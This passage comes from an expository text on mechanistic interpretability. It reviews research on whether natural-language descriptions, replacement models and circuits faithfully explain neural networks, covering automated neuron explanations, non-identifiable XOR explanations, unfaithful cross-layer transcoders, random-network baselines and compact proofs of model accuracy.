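The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Superposition makes features share directions, so even unrelated features can appear connected. For example, two unrelated features of length 1 whose directions are 80 degrees apart have a virtual weight of about 0.17. Researchers call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model.

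In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so a large weight alone does not show that the model uses the connection.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder plus an error term and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight affects the model's predictions and, for some weights, measured whether removing them makes those predictions better or worse.

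For example, the model processes the word ACETYLCHOLINE in pieces, and the correct piece after "IN" is "E". The largest virtual weight in the direct path from "IN" instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model normally outweigh it. Ranking the weights by their effect on predictions removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place.

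Most virtual weights have almost no effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats per token, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% of its value on average. Removing the least effective 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats per token, which lowers that probability by about 10% of its value. Effectiveness does not fully separate useful weights from interference, because some harmful weights also have sizeable effects.

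The description also remains very large. The original transformer has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out its virtual weights produces about 331 million numbers. Removing 70% of these leaves about 99 million, so rebuilding the model from them would take about 34 times as many numbers as the original contains.

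## Can written descriptions of a network's parts regenerate what the parts do?

A replacement model runs on its trained parameters, so it would behave the same way even if every name researchers gave its features, such as "Chinese text", were wrong. Testing the names requires a different experiment, in which the activations come from the written descriptions alone.

### Describing a neuron, then predicting it

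Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this experiment at OpenAI. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them. For each neuron, the test works as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
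2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short description, such as "days of the week".
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, only the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the neuron's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real values, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The score is a correlation, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 4 and 1, the score is still 1, although a network running on the predictions would receive a signal half as strong as it should be.

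OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of seminar notes, gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer. A correlation of 0.147 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity, compared with 64% for a correlation of 0.8. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger subject models.

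Bills and colleagues had a second test that comes closer to reconstruction. They put the simulated activations back into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measured how far its predictions moved:

score = 1 − (change in predictions with simulated activations) / (change in predictions with the neuron's average activation)

If the average changes the predictions by 0.10 and the simulated values change them by 0.06, the score is 0.4. This test takes a lot of compute, and the correlation tracked it reasonably well, so the team mostly used the correlation. The test also replaces one neuron at a time while the rest of the network runs on real values, so it can't show what happens when many descriptions are used at once.

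### High scores for wrong descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and collected other sentences in which the neuron was active. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only half of the words they responded to fit the descriptions. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher original scores were not more accurate.

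A wrong description can score well because the original test used few texts. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%

The mistake would therefore almost always go unnoticed. The research group EleutherAI makes a similar point about a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but broad labels tend to get higher simulation scores.

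Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect behaviour as their descriptions imply. If certain neurons represent years, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, and much less than neurons chosen by directly measuring what they responded to. Part of the problem may be that neurons are too small a unit, since the team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

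Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which makes it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead.

### Running a layer on its labels

Sparse features are often easier to describe than neurons, so written labels should work better for them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to run part of a language model on such labels. They replaced the sixth MLP layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with a trained transcoder that has 32,768 features, exactly 32 of which are active on each token. One language model wrote a one-sentence label for every feature. Another, Llama 3 8B, then read each label with a piece of text and rated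 from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.

Llama predicted far too much activity. Paulo and Belrose therefore rescaled its ratings so that each feature was active about as often, and as strongly, as the real one, and kept only the 32 highest values. They compared the resulting loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

| What replaced the sixth MLP layer | Performance matches a Pythia trained on |
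|---|---|
| The transcoder with its real activations | 25% of the data |
| The transcoder with all activations simulated from labels | 10–15% of the data |
| Nothing (the layer's output set to zero) | About the same as with simulated activations |
| Simulated activations without rescaling | Almost no data |

The labels therefore barely helped the model, since a simulator that ignored them and predicted that every feature was inactive would have done nearly as well. When the researchers simulated only a random portion of the features, the model did worse than when they set that portion to zero. It did better than with zeros when they rescaled the predictions to match the true distribution of activations more exactly. Paulo and Belrose expect that a larger sample for the rescaling would also achieve this, but checking was impractical because even 10,000 texts required 327 million predictions.

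They blame false alarms, in which the simulator predicts that an inactive feature is active. On average, it correctly identified inactive features about 80% of the time. Even at 99%, it would wrongly switch on about 327 features, ten times the number that should be active. Rescaling removes most of the false alarms but also switches off many features that should be on.

### How small errors spread

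This test replaced the values in only one layer and kept the real values everywhere else. A network rebuilt entirely from descriptions would also pass each layer's errors on to the next.

Suppose that every layer has 10,000 features and 10 of them should be active on a given token. A simulator finds all 10 and is wrong about only 1% of the others. It is 99% accurate, yet it switches on about 110 features, 100 of them by mistake. Suppose also that each feature in the next layer reads from 20 features in this one and becomes active if any of them is. Even if every later description is perfect, a feature that should stay off will come on whenever one of its inputs is a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the share of inactive features that wrongly come on is:

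| Layer | Calculation | Wrongly active |
|---|---|---|
| First | | 1% |
| Second | 1 − 0.99^20 | 18% |
| Third | 1 − 0.82^20 | 98% |

By the third layer, nearly everything is on and the network can no longer distinguish one input from another.

Real networks can filter out some stray signals. If a feature needs at least three of its 20 inputs to be active, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% in the second layer. But missed features then do more harm. Suppose exactly three of the inputs should be active, and the simulator detects each one half the time, which is also the share of activity the descriptions accounted for in Huang and colleagues' test. It then detects all three only one time in eight. A rebuilt network needs descriptions that correctly predict both when a feature is active and when it isn't, and a good average score for single features doesn't guarantee either.

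### Putting a whole activation into words

Another approach describes all the activity at one point together, which avoids adding up thousands of separate labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to do this. The first model, the verbaliser, receives the residual stream at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only these paragraphs and tries to recover the original list of numbers. The measure of success is the share of variance explained:

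1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

On three Claude models, the pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstructor seems to rely on the text's meaning rather than a hidden code, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. Editing the text can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

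The verbaliser is given the same activation that the reconstructor must recover, whereas GPT-4 had to predict a neuron's activity on a text from a description written beforehand. The original network therefore has to be run before the verbaliser can write a description, and each description applies to only one token in one text, so the high score does not mean that words can replace a layer.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One wrongly claimed that a text on Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains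 enough information to pick out the activation. A sentence can contain that information and still be wrong about what the activation does in the network.

### Describing when a single weight matters

A description can also cover just a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. They then gave these passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each function takes a token and its neighbours and returns true or false. For one weight, the best function returned true on the words "import" and "from".

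To score a function, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the function returned true. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then did the opposite, keeping the weight on only where the function returned false, and called the share restored the inverse. The score is

the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only where the function is true reduces that rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the function is false reduces the rise to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that is true on more than half of all tokens fails automatically, because it would restore most of the effect while giving little information about the weight.

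The researchers then tested each function on text that had played no part in writing it. The stricter version of this test used ten separate samples, and a weight passed only if its average score was reliably high. They tested nonzero MLP weights from OpenAI's sparse Python model, Drori's sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70m, another dense model:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
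|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind. Some may need a richer language. One weight in the circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight positions back, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on the text before it. The rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which model writes the functions, although the sparse models always had higher rates. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise attributes most of the variation in automated description scores to how researchers set up the procedure.

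A description that passes the test still can't replace the weight it describes. In the test, the function determines where the weight applies, but the weight keeps its trained value. A builder couldn't work out that value from "matters on import and from".

### Agents that explain circuits

A person explaining a circuit usually reads examples, forms a guess, runs an experiment and revises the guess. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent that works this way. It receives a circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes the activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. It can try up to three hypotheses.

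Agents may already know the explanations of famous circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles without running any experiments. Khan and colleagues therefore used 84 small circuits from InterpBench, whose correct explanations come from the programs they implement, and left out those based on the indirect-object task. This reduces the risk that agents recall the answers but doesn't eliminate it, since the circuits include the program that computes the fraction of x's, the main example in *Tracr*.

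The agent had to sort each of 163 components into one of five categories, describe its role, and say what task the whole circuit performs. The researchers checked the categories against an answer key. Two language models graded the descriptions and task statements, and the lower grade counted. On a sample of ten circuits, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

| Model running the agent | Correct categories | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks |
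|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Always choosing the most common category would give 44%. The task column is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. The researchers also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without the prescribed steps. It identified just as many tasks, although it intervened on only 15 of the circuits.

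The description scores matter most for reconstruction, and they are the lowest of the three for every model except Qwen, whose description and task scores are equal. These scores measure how well the agent's description agrees with another description, and Khan and colleagues did not build a component from the agent's description and run it in the network.

Most failures came from the experiments. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests in a sample the researchers graded by hand, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% of Claude's.

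The researchers also tried the agent on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. The paper that identified this circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the small circuits, had only one correct and two partly correct. It often described a component as causing the answer when the component's output was only correlated with the answer.

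## If the rebuilt version matches, is the explanation right?

Most of the rebuilt systems described so far fail to match the original in some way, as circuits do when they don't reproduce a model's errors. But even a copy that gave the same output as the original on every input could be based on a wrong explanation.

### Two ways to compute XOR

To compute XOR, a network could check that at least one of its two input bits is 1 and that they aren't both 1:

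(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

Or it could check whether only *a* is 1 or only *b* is 1:

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

I will call these the "not both" formula and the "only one" formula. They have different intermediate values but always the same output:

| *a*, *b* | *a* OR *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* AND NOT *b* | *b* AND NOT *a* | Output of both formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
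| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same output on all four possible inputs, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but changing an intermediate value can. Suppose we run both formulas on the input 0, 1 but replace one intermediate value with the value it has on the input 1, 0. In the "not both" formula, *a* AND *b* is 0 on both inputs, so the output stays 1. In the "only one" formula, replacing *b* AND NOT *a* changes it from 1 to 0, and the output becomes 0.

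To run this test on a trained network, a researcher has to decide which activations correspond to which part of the formula. If they can choose freely, the test becomes much easier to pass.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to search exhaustively for certain kinds of explanation, and they searched in two ways.

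They first searched for circuits by testing every subset of the network with the rest deleted, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit. There can be so many because a neuron's activations don't determine its label. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when one bit is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count every activation above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. The labels of later neurons only have to be consistent with this choice.

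They also started from the two XOR formulas and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate values. They tested each pairing of neurons and values with interchange interventions, which make corresponding swaps in the network and the formula. The network and the formula agreed after every swap in 159 pairings, including some for each formula, so the same network counts as an implementation of both.

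The two searches found 45,702 explanations in total. These contain fewer different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the searches did not settle even the choice between the two formulas.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but did not solve the problem. In a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

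### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can't search a whole language model exhaustively, but they can search a small part of one. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps to answer, such as one where a model has to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is Simba. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the correct one.

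Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer on its own. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the correct answer. Claiming that these particular 12 neurons produce the answer would therefore be too specific, although the result doesn't show that the model has two different algorithms.

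Circuits that look different can also work alike. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC, the automated search method, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, but they varied how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The different connections therefore don't by themselves show that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

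To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Here the tests did find that the circuits worked differently. In language models, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers can find out whether circuits are interchangeable only by testing each one under the conditions that produced the others.

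### Maps that can match almost anything

Méloux and colleagues paired each part of an algorithm with particular neurons. Researchers often allow more flexible pairings, because trained networks can spread a piece of information over many neurons. To do this, they choose a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, and swap values as follows:

new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(*x*), with some entries taken from φ(*x*′))

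Here *x* is the activation on the base input and *x*′ is the activation on the source input. In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that does the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
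- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks. The proof works because a swap usually creates a combination of values that no real input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation. We can therefore always choose φ so that this activation makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network and the algorithm then agree after every swap, but only because we chose φ to make them agree.

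In one experiment, the team also trained such maps on the task from *Causal Abstraction* in which a network decides whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. The match with the expected algorithm became much worse in the third layer with linear maps, which include rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with more flexible maps. Even when the network had random weights, it agreed with the algorithm after more than 80% of swaps.

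The results were more extreme on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm stores whether the names occur in the order "A and B ... A" or "A and B ... B", and uses this to choose the answer. With a flexible enough map, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm after 100% of swaps. These models cannot do the task, so the match must have come from the map. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network does the task.

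The trained maps never did much better than chance on one algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item before working out the answer. The team thinks the maps were too small for that algorithm. The maps also failed when the indirect-object test used names that had not appeared in training. Testing maps on new inputs may therefore detect some false matches, but the definition of a match does not require a map to work on them.

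### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply to Sutter and colleagues in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough.

They accept the result and grant that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. A researcher can still use the map to work out how to change the network to get any result the algorithm allows. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in untested situations, and an arbitrary map doesn't help with that.

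Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the two results. If the child really uses this method, we would expect it to work with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A map fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect the method to extend to arrows. Geiger and colleagues therefore want maps that use information in the form the system itself uses. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks, though linear maps may be a reasonable choice for many networks.

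Sutter and colleagues also suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. In their largest model, the match under a linear map improved along with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But some networks store information in other ways, and a linear map can miss a real mechanism. Nobody has a general rule for how flexible the map should be.

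### A transcoder that skips a step

An explanation can also match for the wrong reason because of how researchers trained the substitute. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and his co-authors tested transcoders on a network whose mechanism they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. It computes

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

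*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer has one:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The sum of *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* is therefore the number of pairs whose two values differ, and *i* is 1 only if the values differ in both pairs.

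The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and its second-layer features were never active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the final answer is true, and the other four detected that one of the pairs matched. The transcoder had learned a lookup table that goes straight from the inputs to the answer, whereas the network takes two steps.

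The training method encourages this. The sparsity penalty depends mainly on the number of active features, so once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write the second layer's output as well adds little to the penalty. Some versions of the penalty also depend on how strongly a feature writes, but they combine its writing to all layers into one length. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features would have a total of 2. In a per-layer transcoder, one feature cannot write to both layers, and when the team trained one on the same network, its second-layer features correctly read *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*.

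The cross-layer transcoder matches the output of each layer as well as the final output, which is a stricter test than matching the final output alone. But it still computes *i* differently from the original network. If we set *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* to 0 after the first layer, *i* becomes 0 in the original network but stays the same in the transcoder's version, where it doesn't depend on those values.

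### Does the skipped step matter?

In an online discussion of the work, one commenter asked for inputs on which the replacement and the original give different outputs. The commenter thought some should be easy to find using inputs other than 1 and −1, and cared about an unfaithful mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Lange liked the proposed test but thought faithfulness requires more than agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks could both multiply any numbers correctly, and so agree on every input, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

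A second commenter pointed out that a single layer can compute this function and asked whether it matters which circuit we see. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. The lookup table is as good as the correct account for predicting outputs on these 16 inputs, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to change the network or needs to know whether it computes its answers or has memorised them.

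The team found signs of the same problem in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder can also give different accounts of the same prediction. Gemma correctly continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead. Doing so had a similar effect on a licence the team made up. The team found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggests instead that the model memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism,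 and the team accepts that the cross-layer graph could be correct.

This complicates the comparison in *Circuit Tracing*, where replacement models with cross-layer transcoders matched the original's predictions more often and gave shorter graphs. Some of those graphs may be shorter because they leave out real steps. The team suggested penalising each layer's output separately to remove the incentive to leave steps out, but had not tested this. A commenter who had tried something similar on a Qwen model saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

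Per-layer transcoders can learn the wrong mechanism too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. When 5% of the training data consisted of the same list, 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, the transcoder learned a single feature for that whole list. The original layer doesn't treat this list specially, but the transcoder is trained to use few features at once, and this one feature replaces three.

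In this case, a small change to the input reveals the error. Changing the first number changes only the first output of the original layer, but it changes all three outputs of the memorised feature. Olah penalised such differences during training, which almost eliminated the feature. He describes the results as very preliminary, and does not expect a good transcoder of a real model to match the model's responses to small input changes exactly, because superposition blurs them.

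### Networks with random weights

Some measures give good scores even when there is no learned mechanism to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In most of the copies, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones.

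They measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and how well a language model could use written descriptions of features to recognise where the features were active. On both measures, the random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones. The description scores of random and trained networks differed more in the smallest models but overlapped in the largest. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations. The description scores then fell to about chance.

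The features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so a description such as "the word stop" can be accurate. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the usual scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues argue that a high score alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks.

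One recommended check is to routinely run the same method on a randomised copy of the network. Only results better than the copy's can count as evidence about what the trained network learned, and only by the amount they are better. The comparison doesn't work for every measure. For example, loss recovered means little in a random network, which predicts text very badly with or without the autoencoder.

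Experiments that change a model's behaviour also need the right baseline. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to help it choose the right capital city. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The neurons affect the model's preference for the correct answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

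*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this kind of mistake, in which researchers measure something other than what they claim, from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A random baseline can help with the first problem, but it wouldn't help researchers choose between two XOR formulas that both fit a trained network.

### Choosing between explanations that match

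One response is to require the rebuilt version to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. Olah notes that two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. Comparing intermediate values and the effects of interventions rules out many explanations that only match outputs, including the transcoder that skips a step. But Méloux and colleagues found 159 pairings that passed such a test. The test is more informative if researchers decide how the parts correspond before they see the results, keep that correspondence simple, and check it on new inputs.

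Another response is to prefer the shorter explanation. This often helps, since it rules out a lookup table, which would be enormous for a large task. But an explanation's length depends on the language used to write it. With AND, OR and NOT, the "not both" formula uses four operations and the "only one" formula uses five. If "AND NOT" counts as a single operation, both use three. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and asked why an entirely different candidate should be rejected for having one extra node. Simplicity can even favour the wrong explanation, as it did when the sparsity penalty rewarded the transcoder for skipping a step.

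A third response is to accept that several explanations can be correct. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, they may not need it to be the only correct one.

Sun and Toneva, whose experiment with 600 small networks compared sorting with counting, offer a more precise version. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method estimates this without anyone having to write the interpretations down:

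1. Make two versions of each network by changing parts that lie outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact.
2. Check whether the activations of one version are more similar to those of its sibling than to those of a version of the other network.
3. Repeat this many times for both networks, and let *p* be the share of comparisons in which the sibling is more similar.

The score is

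1 − |2*p* − 1|

If the two networks work alike, the sibling should win about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the sibling always wins, the score is 0.

On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that they use different circuits. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. But to use the method, researchers need to know which parts of a model lie outside the circuit, so it depends on circuits that may be incomplete, as the GPT-2 small circuit is.

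Whether two explanations count as equivalent also depends on which maps researchers allow. If any map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that every network that computes XOR and meets their assumptions implements both formulas. The formulas would then be equivalent for all such networks, as would any two algorithms for the same task. With a fixed, simple map, the two formulas are different explanations, and a network built to follow one can fail the test for the other.

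## Can an explanation be graded by what it proves or predicts?

The tests described so far mostly compare two systems, or two versions of one system, by running them. Researchers can also grade an explanation by what it lets them work out about the original network without running it on every input. Someone who knows how a network finds the largest of four numbers should be able to predict how often it fails, and to prove that it usually succeeds without doing nearly as much work as trying every combination.

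### Short proofs of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) graded explanations by what they prove. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

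The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On the input 3, 17, 41, 40, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention, the 40 about 23%, and the other two almost none.

A proof in this work is a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, together with an argument that the bound is valid for any network of this design. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs, which use the explanation to different degrees. They compared the number of operations each program takes with the accuracy it proves:

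| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also shortcuts for the attention scores and the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on the network's scores being a weighted average of what the head copies, plus a direct contribution from the last number. To show that the network is right on 12, 5, 30, 9, it is enough to check simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 30, 9 and 5, 5, 30, 9, which contain at most three different numbers. The shortcuts in the last proof save few operations at this size but would save more in a network with a larger vocabulary.

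All four proofs concern the same networks, so the falling percentages show how much is lost by using a shorter proof. A proof must assume the worst possible value for anything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, by analogy with mean and resample ablation.

Assuming the worst for each part separately can be much too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a network lowers the right answer's lead by 3 when the largest number is above 32, and another lowers it by 3 when the largest number is 32 or below. The lead always falls by 3, but adding the two worst cases gives 6. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on the largest number can add the two effects together before taking the worst case. Without this step, the third proof's bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

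Unexplained noise causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the right answer leads by 10, and 20 small errors each raise or lower the lead by 1. If their directions are random, they usually change the lead by about 4 or 5 in total, and the answer stays the same. But a proof has to allow for a loss of 20 unless someone can show that the errors never all lower the lead at once. Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the tables behind the attention scores. Each simplification was accurate, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than its actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a largely correct explanation of a network with many layers could still fail to yield a useful proof.

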